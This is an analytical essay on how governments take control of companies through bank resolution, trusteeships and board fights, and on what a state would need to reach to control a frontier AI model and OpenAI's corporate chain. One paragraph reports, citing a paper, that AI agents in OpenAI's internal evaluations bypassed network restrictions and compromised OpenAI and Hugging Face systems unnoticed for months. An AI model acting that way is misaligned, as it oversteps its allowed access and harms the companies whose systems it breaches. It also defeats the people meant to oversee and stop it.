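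The resolution of Silicon Valley Bank resembled multiple point of entry, but it was largely improvised. The bank had only recently grown large enough to need a resolution plan, and the Financial Stability Board found that regulators had relatively little planning information and very little time. The bank also lacked the long-term debt that a bail-in needs. The Board thinks such debt would have helped.

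### Are regulators too scared to use the new tools?

Jeffery Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Too Scared to Use* (2026) that both bank cases are evidence that the resolution system built after 2008 does not work in a crisis. The first of Zhang's two arguments is that a panic affects the whole banking system, while resolution deals with one firm at a time. Even a perfect resolution of Silicon Valley Bank would not have reassured depositors at similar banks. In March 2023 the Federal Reserve set up a new lending programme for the whole sector, which a receivership could not have replaced.

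His second argument is about regulators' incentives. In a panic, they know little about what will happen next, companies and politicians press them for a bailout, and a mistake could put millions of people out of work. Zhang sees an "exceedingly low probability" that they will try something for the first time then, and expects them to use whatever worked before. The new tool then remains untested, which makes it even less attractive in the next panic.

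The Financial Stability Board reaches the opposite conclusion from the same events. It says the Swiss authorities had an alternative they could have carried out, but preferred another option in the circumstances. On this view, Credit Suisse showed that a decade of planning had produced a usable plan. The Board also considers the American failures to have been resolved effectively, because shareholders and unsecured creditors were not bailed out.

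Silicon Valley Bank is weak evidence for Zhang's claim about untested tools. The FDIC put the bank into receivership and set up a bridge bank, as it had done with other banks. It departed from normal practice by protecting uninsured deposits, mainly because it feared runs on other banks. This supports Zhang's first argument better than his second. However, the resolution plan the bank filed in 2022 does seem to have played little part.

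Credit Suisse fits his second argument much better, and the Board's findings strengthen that argument. If the documents, valuations, money and foreign cooperation were in place, technical obstacles cannot explain the decision to sell. The Swiss authorities feared that converting so many bonds would frighten markets already shaken by the American failures, and they doubted that customers would return to a recapitalised Credit Suisse. Outsiders were less worried. Representatives of 13 large investors told the Board that the market had generally expected a resolution with losses for bondholders. A Swiss expert group found that most of the people it interviewed considered a global financial crisis much less likely than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did.

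The best evidence against Zhang is FINMA's statement that it would have carried out the bail-in that Sunday if UBS had not agreed to the merger. Nobody can test that claim, but it suggests that regulators might use an untried tool when they have no buyer, and a country's largest bank may well lack one. FINMA also says that resolution should always be a last resort, used only when no other option would stabilise the bank equally well. Under that rule, regulators will usually choose a sale to a willing buyer over resolution, however good the resolution plan is.

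The Board is also judging a system that it helped to design. It prepared its review in consultation with the authorities involved, and its members approved the text. Its finding that the bail-in was feasible is still useful, because those authorities had seen the documents, but it is weaker evidence about whether officials would choose a bail-in next time. Zhang suggests extending the system to somewhat smaller institutions, so that regulators can practise on failures that matter less. This might work, although more firms would have to pay for planning, and Gould already thinks it costs the largest banks too much.

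### Nexperia: control at the Dutch head office

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers buy in enormous numbers. It has its head office in the Netherlands and does much of its assembly and testing in China, especially in Dongguan. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, owns the group through a chain of intermediate companies. Nexperia B.V., a Dutch company in the middle of the group, owns the Chinese subsidiaries.

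On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential supplies in an emergency. The order allowed him to block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of its chips. The ministry did not take ownership of the company, and ordinary production could continue. The ministry said it had found serious failings in the company's governance and feared the loss of important technology.

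The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes about how companies are run, intervened separately. At the request of Nexperia's own managers, it suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder. It appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares in the Dutch business under an administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares but could no longer use them to choose the board. Unlike the minister, who could only veto decisions, the court's appointees could also make them.

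This worked almost at once in the Netherlands, but not in China. On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components. Nexperia made many of its silicon wafers in Europe and sent them to China to be cut and packaged, so the ban blocked products that European customers needed. Carmakers began to warn of shortages. The Chinese unit told its employees to follow local managers and said they could refuse outside instructions. The Dutch head office then stopped sending wafers to the plant in Dongguan.

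Nexperia B.V. owned the Chinese subsidiaries outright, so the chain of control formally extended to them. The Dutch head office had the voting rights and the European wafer supply, but the local managers had the factory, the staff and the support of the Chinese government, whose courts would hear any dispute. Either side could stop production, but neither could easily continue it alone.

China later relaxed the export ban for civilian products, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November 2025. The Dutch court's measures stayed in place, and the dispute continued through lawsuits in both countries. In September 2026 Wingtech reported that a court in Dongguan had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia B.V. and a Dutch affiliate, according to the Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). The Dongguan court also froze Nexperia B.V.'s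 stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, two of them wholly owned. A freeze usually prevents an owner from selling its shares, and these shares connect the Dutch head office to its Chinese factories. *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang Jie, 2026) reports that Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others for helping to enforce the Dutch measures.

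Nexperia B.V. responded in November by filing a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam. According to the Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026), the defendants are Wingtech, its founder and two of Nexperia's own Chinese entities. Nexperia B.V. accuses them of breaking internal agreements and building a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the claim. When a parent company sues its subsidiaries, it is a sign that ordinary corporate control has failed, since the parent could otherwise have replaced their directors.

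On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber imposed further restrictions on Wingtech at Nexperia's request. The Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) describes an order to withdraw certain claims in the Chinese litigation, with penalties of up to €300 million if Wingtech does not comply. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. The penalties may still matter because Wingtech has a large asset in the Netherlands. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's share price fell 8.6% on 16 November and had lost more than 70% since the start of the year.

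Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials plan to ask investors whether they would take a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. It also reports that the officials deny planning to divide the company, while Wingtech says they themselves proposed separating the Chinese operations. In practice, the Dutch and Chinese halves have been acting against each other for a year. A buyer would have to decide how much to pay for Chinese subsidiaries that the Dutch head office owns but does not fully control.

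### Rosneft Deutschland: control without ownership

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Rosneft was one of Germany's largest oil refiners. It held its German interests through two Berlin companies, Rosneft Deutschland and RN Refining & Marketing. *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft’s German assets from US sanctions* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, puts their stakes at 54.17% of the PCK refinery in Schwedt, 24% of a refinery in Karlsruhe and 28.57% of one in Bavaria. The Schwedt refinery supplies Berlin's airport and much of the fuel for north-eastern Germany.

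On 16 September 2022 the German economy ministry put Rosneft Deutschland and RN Refining & Marketing under the trusteeship of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates energy networks. It used the Energy Security Act, which allows this when a company is essential to the energy supply. Business partners had been leaving the two companies because of their links to Russia, and some were refusing services that the refineries needed, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*.

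The trustee's powers resemble those of a controlling shareholder. Rosneft remains the owner, but the Bundesnetzagentur's *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2026), a notice to banks and business partners, explains that the owners can no longer give instructions. The agency votes the companies' shares and has appointed their managers, and any disposal of their assets needs its approval. The agency also prevents uncontrolled outflows of money from the companies.

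Germany entered the two German companies between Rosneft in Moscow and the Schwedt refinery. It could not have entered Rosneft itself, and it did not enter the refinery directly. RN Refining & Marketing holds part of the Schwedt stake through a further company, and the Bundesnetzagentur describes the majority as belonging to the two Berlin companies together, so entering only one might have left the trustee without a majority. Because the order covered two sister companies, this was multiple point of entry in the broad sense, although one authority handled both and kept them together.

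The arrangement has lasted more than four years, and the refineries have kept running. In March 2023 Germany's highest administrative court upheld its legal basis in a first challenge, rejecting a suit by the owners, who were based in Luxembourg and Moscow (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig*, 2023).

But a majority of the votes at Schwedt does not give the trustee full control, since Shell and Eni own the rest. By May 2026, some of the refinery's shareholders had still not approved a plan to make synthetic aviation fuel on the site, according to *Rettung der Raffinerie PCK in Schwedt* (Görke, Wissler and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions from opposition members of parliament to the government.

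Crude oil has been a bigger problem. After the Schwedt refinery gave up Russian crude, it bought increasing amounts from Kazakhstan, delivered by pipeline across Russia. Russia's energy ministry stopped that transit from 1 May 2026, according to a German ministry statement to DW. Germany then asked Poland about another route. IntelliNews' *Germany in talks with Poland over oil route for Schwedt refinery* reports that the Polish pipeline operator would deliver only if Shell or Eni received the oil. The operator would not supply the company under German state control because of that company's Russian ties.

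The German subsidiaries faced similar trouble when the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft in October 2025. They needed an exemption because Rosneft still owned them, and the first one was due to expire in April 2026. OSW reports that some contractors refused to sign agreements running beyond that date and that refineries had difficulty ordering crude, which firms usually order weeks ahead. The United States made the exemption indefinite in March 2026, a week after Germany had made the trusteeship more permanent.

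Under the Energy Security Act, the ministry had to renew the trusteeship every six months. The new order, issued on 27 February 2026 under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, has no fixed end date, but it depends on the EU sanctions that bar business with the two companies. The shareholders lose their voting rights while the order lasts, according to a European Commission spokesperson quoted in UNN's *EU to allow Berlin long-term control over Rosneft's German assets*. The Commission examined the change under its merger rules, much as it would if a company had bought a competitor. Those rules concern control, which the law evidently treats as separate from ownership.

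Rosneft challenged the new order at the end of March, at first only as a procedural safeguard, according to osna.fm's *Germany Negotiates Potential Pause with Rosneft Over Dispute Blocking German Refinery Operations*. By late October 2026 the suit was on hold, according to a government answer cited in the news report *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Bund sieht Versorgungssicherheit für PCK-Raffinerie gestärkt* (2026) reports that crude supply had improved by July, when the economy ministry pointed to new replacement deliveries.

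It is still undecided who should own the companies. OSW says the German government would prefer Rosneft to sell voluntarily, because nationalisation could bring Russian retaliation and claims for compensation. Waiting also has legal risks. Görke and colleagues quote a passage from the 2023 judgment in which the court warned that a trusteeship that lasted long enough could have the same effect as expropriation, though the court did not say how many years that would take.

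### How far did each entry reach?

| Case | Where the authorities intervened | What they could direct or transfer | What stayed beyond their control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | No company entered, though a bail-in at the holding company was ready | The whole group, by sale to UBS | American securities law, which also applied to the sale |
| Silicon Valley Bank | The American bank and, separately, the British bank | Both banks' deposits, loans and staff | The parent, which sued over its deposits |
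| Nexperia | The Dutch business in the middle of the group | The head office, Wingtech's votes and European production | The Chinese factories and Wingtech itself |
| Rosneft Deutschland | Two German subsidiaries | Their votes, managers and payments | Rosneft itself, the other refinery owners and the pipelines |

Dutch and German officials could quickly replace managers or suspend an owner's rights, and their courts supported them. They had trouble when they needed something from people who answered to someone else. At Nexperia, these people worked for a subsidiary that the Dutch head office owned, so share ownership alone was a poor guide to who would obey. At Schwedt, the trustee needed crude from pipelines that it had never owned, so even full control of the two Berlin companies would not have been enough to secure it.

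A parent left outside the procedure also tends to resist it. SVB Financial Group, Wingtech and Rosneft all went to court, partly because they survived with money or a government behind them. Entering the parent would not end litigation either, as Credit Suisse's AT1 bondholders have shown. But a parent that still exists can also resist outside court. Wingtech had allies inside the Chinese factories, and the Russian state, which controls Rosneft, could close a pipeline.

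These four cases are thin evidence that states should enter at the top whenever they can, because none of the states did so. Only Credit Suisse, of the four, had a single-entry plan, and nobody knows whether its customers would have come back on the Monday if the plan had been used. The Netherlands and Germany could not choose the top company, since Wingtech is Chinese and Rosneft is Russian. Their difficulties may have come from a conflict between governments rather than from the point of entry. China would presumably have objected to a Dutch takeover of Nexperia whichever Dutch company the order had named.

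The authorities also had different goals. Swiss and American regulators had a weekend to stop a run, Germany wanted to keep fuel flowing for years, and the Netherlands wanted to keep technology and production in Europe. A procedure that achieves one of these goals may be useless for another. These cases are well known partly because they went wrong or nearly did, so they probably make entry look harder than it usually is. The FDIC has taken over thousands of smaller banks with far less trouble, though most had no foreign subsidiaries and involved no hostile government.

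## What must a state control in order to control a frontier model?

Regulators choose a bank's point of entry so that losses within the group can be passed up to the parent's investors. An AI developer may have no losses when a government takes it over. The government may instead want to end a training run, withdraw a model from customers or move the weights to a guarded site. It would have to enter at a company from which its instructions can reach the engineers who carry them out.

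The government needs to know who can dismiss whom and who has a copy of the model. A map of who has lent to whom is of little help. Partial success is also less useful than it is with a bank. A bail-in that covers nine-tenths of a loss leaves only a tenth for others to bear, but if a government secures nine of the ten copies of a model it considers dangerous, the last copy can still be used.

### Owning, possessing and operating

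A model's weights are a file that does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable computers with the right software. To control a model, a state has to reach the people who hold each of the things in the table below. Each thing can have an owner, a possessor and an operator. The owner has a legal right to use it and keep others away from it, the possessor has it on their machines or premises, and the operator has the skill and access to make it work. For a parked car, these might be a leasing company, a garage and whoever has the key.

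| What the state must reach | Who may own it | Who may possess it | Who can operate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights | The lab, or a sister company that holds the group's intellectual property | Anyone whose machines store a copy, including cloud firms | Anyone with a copy, serving code and enough chips |
| Training and serving code | Usually the lab | The lab, with serving code also at cloud firms | Engineers who know the code |
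| Computing power | A cloud firm, a landlord or a lender | The data centre's operator | The tenant who is logged in, and the operator, who can cut the power |
| Access credentials, such as passwords and encryption keys | The company that issued them | Individual engineers and automated systems | Whoever has them, until an administrator cancels them |
| Key staff | Nobody | Nobody, though an employer has their contracts | The staff themselves, who can resign |
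| Rights to license and release the model | The lab, less whatever it has already licensed away | Nobody, since a right has no location | Directors and managers with authority to approve a release |

Model weights differ from most property that states have seized because they can be copied, and a copy works as well as the original. When Germany took charge of Rosneft's refinery stakes, there was only one Schwedt refinery. With weights, a court can confirm that the state owns them while someone else runs a copy.

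A cloud firm that supplies a model's computing power can switch off the machines even if it has no right to use the model and no key to decrypt it. After Amazon's reported role in the Fable 5 restriction, The Cairo Review suggested that control over releases may end up split among labs, cloud providers and governments.

Training code matters because a government may want to change a model as well as run it. The blogger jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for a few years, imagines in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the American government obtains Anthropic's latest model without the contract terms it disliked. The model still refuses some military and surveillance tasks because training built those refusals into its weights. The government has a working copy, but it needs the training code and people who understand it to get the model it wanted.

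Even someone with authority over all of this may not know when to use it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) distinguishes technical control, meaning that someone can monitor and stop a system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Its main example dates from May to July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. An official whom the state had put in charge of OpenAI that May could legally have stopped the agents but would have had no obvious reason to do so.

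### How far a parent's control extends

As in the Tarn example, a parent controls a subsidiary by replacing its directors with new ones, who then instruct the managers. A parent that owns every share can usually do the paperwork in a day.

The new directors owe duties to the subsidiary, whoever appointed them, and must be able to justify an instruction as good for that company. American courts rarely enforce this when the subsidiary has a sole owner and can pay its debts, since nobody else's money is at stake. But a minority shareholder with, say, 5% of a lab can sue over an order to give its most valuable asset to the state for nothing, and a judge may suspend the order while the case continues.

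OpenAI and Anthropic both operate through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. They must also consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects (Fenwick, *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties*, 2026). A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that these directors, unlike those of an ordinary Delaware company, do not have to seek the best price for shareholders when control of the company changes hands. They could presumably accept a government's offer over a higher rival bid, or reject the government's offer, because they thought doing so served the public purpose.

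The dispute behind that ruling also shows that a list of shareholders may not reveal who controls a company. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, arranged to borrow about $28 million from investment funds that could convert their debt into shares. Conversion would have cut the other stockholders' stake from 74.5% to 15%. A separate agreement let the funds appoint a majority of the board and veto a range of decisions, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026). If a state had bought out all the other stockholders before the conversion, it would have owned almost three-quarters of MPower without being able to choose a majority of its board.

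A lab's existing contracts still bind it after its directors change. If it has promised a customer two years of access and breaks that promise, it will owe damages, and a court may order it to provide the access. Foreign law can be a harder obstacle. For example, Nexperia's Dutch head office owned its Chinese subsidiaries but could not make their managers follow its orders.

### Ben & Jerry's: every share, but not the board

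Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and became its only shareholder. To get the deal, it agreed to leave the company with an independent board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs the arrangement from the merger documents. Unilever appointed the chief executive, through whom it directed the staff, the money and the daily business. It filled only two of the board's 11 seats. Nine independent directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could request a colleague's removal.

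The independent directors were responsible for protecting the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged would damage that integrity. Vermont law required them to act in good faith, with ordinary care, and in what they reasonably believed to be the company's best interests. This last requirement was loose enough to allow much that Unilever disliked. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the board objected.

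For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. Then in July 2021 the board decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The company announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, whose business made and sold the ice cream in Israel.

Each side then ran into limits on its control. Ben & Jerry's had removed the occupied territories from Zinger's licence in 2020, but he kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law bars sellers from discriminating by location. The employees who ran the company's website reported to the chief executive, so the 2021 announcement included a sentence about staying in Israel that the board had rejected, and the board had to give its own version to NBC News. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with Zinger by transferring the business rights in Israel and the territories to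 him, with no end date. The board sued Unilever for bypassing it, and they settled that December.

Unilever suffered too when at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, but Fried and Reiter point out that it had published disappointing results at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the boycott caused.

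In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited independent directors of Ben & Jerry's to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which ended the terms of the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the board's eight members had left by late January 2026. The company's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, objected in *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), citing a clause in the merger agreement that barred Unilever from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked in writing. Magnum had changed the conditions for board membership rather than removing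 Mittal by name, and the former directors say it had no right to do that either.

The courts have mostly favoured the owner so far. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in a later lawsuit and part of an eighth. He found that the board's powers are "limited and outlined exhaustively" and do not include suing on the company's behalf (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Days after the ruling the company named three new independent directors. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, said it had added them improperly, which a company spokesperson disputed (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*, 2026). The charity has said it will close by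 the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding, but Magnum calls this account a mischaracterisation (Brady, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry’s while its cofounder campaigns*, 2026).

An owner that directs the staff has a large advantage over a board that can only forbid things. Unilever controlled the website and the transfer to Zinger, while the board could object, sue and talk to the press. But Unilever and then Magnum took more than four years to remove the independent directors, and a government worried about a model might have only hours to act. An AI developer could also give its protected directors power over training and release, which would make it harder for an owner to bypass them through the chief executive.

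### Fried and Reiter on mission guardians

Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for directors who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. As far as they can tell, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined such guardians with investors whose interests conflict sharply with the mission.

The usual criticism of guardians is that they do too little. Fried and Reiter attribute versions of it to Roberto Tallarita, Gad Weiss and a *Harvard Law Review* note, among others. On this view, a company needs money, partners, its founders and employees who own shares, and all of them push it towards profit until the guardians give way. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss them and nothing rewards them for succeeding, so they may harm investors and defeat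 their own purpose. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream in the West Bank, but Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell it there. Fried and Reiter interpret the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023 in the same way. They think investors are safer if a large majority of shareholders can dismiss the guardians, a power they call a "kill switch". Anthropic's shareholders have this power.

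Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who were Anthropic's outside lawyers, had already made the case for guardians in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They described a trust whose members, experts in AI and ethics, would gradually gain the power to elect most of the company's directors. They argued that if AI will transform society, a company that develops it may need board members whom investors did not choose. Fried and Reiter concede that guardians could benefit society, but write that they do not know whether OpenAI should have them.

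Their evidence for guardians doing too much comes from two companies, one of them Ben & Jerry's. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The August ruling, which came after their paper, makes Ben & Jerry's a weaker example of directors whom nobody can dismiss. They anticipate this objection in a footnote, saying that the legality of the term limits was still in dispute and that everyone had acted for over four years as if the directors were unaccountable. That fairly describes how Unilever, the owner, behaved, but Unilever may have misjudged its own powers.

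Guardians who can override investors can also override a state that has bought the investors' shares. If those shares carry a kill switch, a state that bought enough of them could use it.

### Entering an invented group

Suppose a parent company, P, owns every share in two companies. Lab L owns the weights and the code, and keeps its copy of the model on its own computers. It has directors but no staff. Service Company S employs all the engineers and researchers, who hold the passwords and work for L under a contract. L has also licensed a copy of the model to Cloud C, an independent company that runs it for customers in its own data centres. The licence has two years left. All four companies are in the same country.

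If the state enters at P, it takes over P and votes P's shares to replace the directors of L and S. The new directors tell the engineers to shut down L's copy. Single point of entry works well within the group. But P has no shares in C, so L's new directors have only the licence rights against C. If the licence allows L to suspend the service for safety reasons, they can require C to switch off its copy. Otherwise they can offer C money, withhold later versions, or break the contract and face a lawsuit, while C's copy keeps running.

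If the state enters at L alone, it controls the company that owns the model but not the engineers who know how to run it. They answer to S, and P still chooses S's directors. P could have S do only what the services contract requires, or give notice and withdraw the staff. SVB Financial Group fought its former bank in a similar way once the two were under separate control. L's directors could still stop L's copy without the engineers by sending an electrician to cut the power to L's computers. They have the same licence rights against C as before.

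**Entry at L, S and C.** Three orders put the state in charge of every company that has a copy of the model or employs someone who can use it. P keeps its shares in L and S but, if the orders resemble Germany's at Rosneft, cannot vote them. P can still sue, and it can stop sending money. If L and S depended on P for cash, the state will then have to pay the engineers itself. Entering C is also drastic, because the state takes over a cloud business with thousands of other customers to reach one file.

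| Entry at | What the state's appointees can direct | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| P | L's copy, the code and the engineers | C's copy, except as the licence allows |
| L alone | L's computers and its contract rights | The engineers, and C's copy except as the licence allows |
| L, S and C | Both copies, the engineers and C's data centres | P's cash, and any copy that none of the three has |

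A direct order to C about that one copy would do less damage than a takeover of C, although lawyers would call it regulation, not entry. Combined with entry at P, the order would give the state everything the three entries would, plus P's cash.

### A test for whether an entry is enough

No regulator has published a test for this. The one proposed here is an inference from bank practice and from the invented group:

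> An entry suffices only if the people it puts in charge can bind every holder of what is needed.

What a state must control depends on its aim. To stop a model, it must disable every working copy, but it can leave the weights where they are if it can cut the power or cancel the passwords. To run a model, it needs only one copy, along with the code, computers, credentials and operators needed to run it. To be the only one running the model, it must also stop every other copy. To build the next model, it also needs training code, far more computing power and the researchers.

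The state's appointees can bind a holder if they can impose a serious consequence for refusing. An owner's votes bind a subsidiary's directors because the owner can vote to replace them. A licence binds a cloud firm within its terms. An employment contract binds engineers while they keep the job, and a direct order binds anyone the state's own courts can punish.

By this test, entry at P is enough to run the model, because P's subsidiaries have everything needed to run it. It is enough to stop the model only if the licence lets L switch off C's copy. Entry at L alone is not enough to run the model, and it stops only L's copy unless the licence lets L switch off C's as well. Entry at L, S and C is enough to run the model, and also to stop it unless C keeps another copy with a foreign partner that C cannot command. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, no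 entry into any company is enough to stop the model.

The test is only a minimum, and an entry that passes it may still fail in practice because engineers make mistakes, a court suspends the order or the shutdown procedure doesn't work. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop a system as "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. A government that relies on such a power would be wise to rehearse it while still on good terms with the developer.

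### What if the staff leave?

Engineers are the hardest part for a state to control, because they can quit. jhallard argues that this could make legal control nearly worthless. Labs have no settled method for building a frontier model, and much of what their staff know was learned by doing and never written down. A government can seize chips and files, but it cannot make a researcher "show up and sprint 80 hours a week". Researchers can easily move to a rival in California, which does not enforce noncompete agreements. Many of the most valuable ones are already rich, and some chose their employer for its mission.

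In jhallard's imagined conflict, the government wins at every stage against Anthropic but ends up with a lab that has fallen behind. A few senior researchers resign first, and their teams need reorganising. Investors worry about political risk, so the lab can't raise the money for computers it has promised to pay for. The government rescues it in return for board seats, and the extra procedures slow the work further. Customers and staff gradually move to competitors. A copy of the model that the government obtained at the outset would no longer be at the frontier within a quarter.

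jhallard, who knows the work, offers this as a thought experiment and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. There is some evidence that employees' threat to leave is real. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees said they would go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and the chief executive returned, and Fried and Reiter report that the board gave way. The Cairo Review expects the same difficulty in China, where the government has far more power over companies. It says a nationalised Chinese lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

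jhallard also mentions that Meta hired leading researchers away from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and, at the time of the essay, had still not caught up. This supports the view that a lab's ability depends on a particular group of people working together. But it also suggests that researchers who walk out of a nationalised lab may not recreate it elsewhere, at least not quickly, so the threat to leave would cost them something too. A government could also offer large bonuses for staying, as companies often do after a takeover, though these would work less well on people who already have enough money.

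The damage caused by staff leaving depends on what the government wants to achieve. Shutting a model down takes a few people who know where the copies are and how to switch them off, and the state needs them only for days. Keeping an existing model in service takes a larger team, but other engineers could learn much of that work. The argument that a state needs the staff's know-how is strongest when a government wants to own a lab that stays at the frontier year after year. If a government took control because it feared a model, it might not mind the lab falling behind, but it would mind if a rival beyond its control took the lead.

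Automation may weaken the argument further. jhallard expects labs to automate support and operations first, then software engineering, but does not know whether the core researchers' work will be automated too. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one with 15 executives overseeing automated research looks more like a defence contractor, which governments have long experience of managing. In such a lab, the state would need computers, weights and credentials more, and staff who could resign less. jhallard calls waiting for this "nationalization by patience" and thinks the political incentives all favour acting sooner.

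## Where would control have to pass at OpenAI?

OpenAI is a nonprofit that controls a business. When the group reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the business's shares and the exclusive right to appoint its directors. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff owned the rest. A government that bought their shares would therefore gain little control over the business.

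### The companies in the group

The nonprofit began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware corporation, and is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In 2019 the nonprofit added for-profit subsidiaries and capped profits at 100 times any investment, according to Wikipedia.

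In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, pressed it to reconsider. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control. The reorganisation closed on 28 October 2025. It turned the for-profit business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and ended the profit caps, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains.

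The ownership structure below OpenAI Group is less clear. The best clue is a January 2026 California filing about a political committee on child safety. The filing appears to list OpenAI Global, LLC as the 99% owner of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and Microsoft and OAI Corporation as the two owners of OpenAI Global (OpenAI, 2026). OpCo is the former OpenAI L.P., renamed in 2023, according to a company statement quoted in KidzSearch's *File:OpenAI corporate structure.svg*. OAI Corporation presumably belongs to OpenAI Group. If so, the chain runs from the Foundation through OpenAI Group, OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global to OpCo.

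OpCo employs at least some of the people who do the group's work. A deputy general counsel of OpCo signed the 2025 agreement with California on the nonprofit's behalf. But none of these documents names the company that owns or stores the model weights. OpCo is a reasonable guess, though OpenAI could equally keep its intellectual property in OpenAI Global or another subsidiary.

A share offering might settle the question, because American companies normally list their main subsidiaries when they sell shares to the public. OpenAI filed its first paperwork in June 2026, but confidentially, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. OpenAI has since delayed the offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

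### Who owns OpenAI Group, and who controls it

The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and date from the closing in October 2025.

| Holder | Share of the equity | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant for more | Appoints every director and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Appoints nobody, but may vote to remove directors |
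| Current and former staff, and other investors | 47% | Appoint nobody, but may vote to remove directors |

The Foundation's warrant would give it more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The companies' joint statement, quoted by Sherwood News, gives Microsoft's 27% stake on an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts rights that could become shares as though they already had. If part of Microsoft's interest is still in OpenAI Global, as the January filing suggests, Microsoft may have fewer than 27% of the votes in OpenAI Group.

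OpenAI's fundraising has probably shrunk these stakes a little, but it doesn't affect who appoints the board. Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI is now seeking up to $20 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would dilute existing holders by less than 2%.

The Foundation's power comes from Class N common stock, which only it holds. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which California dropped its objections to the reorganisation. While the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the stock up.

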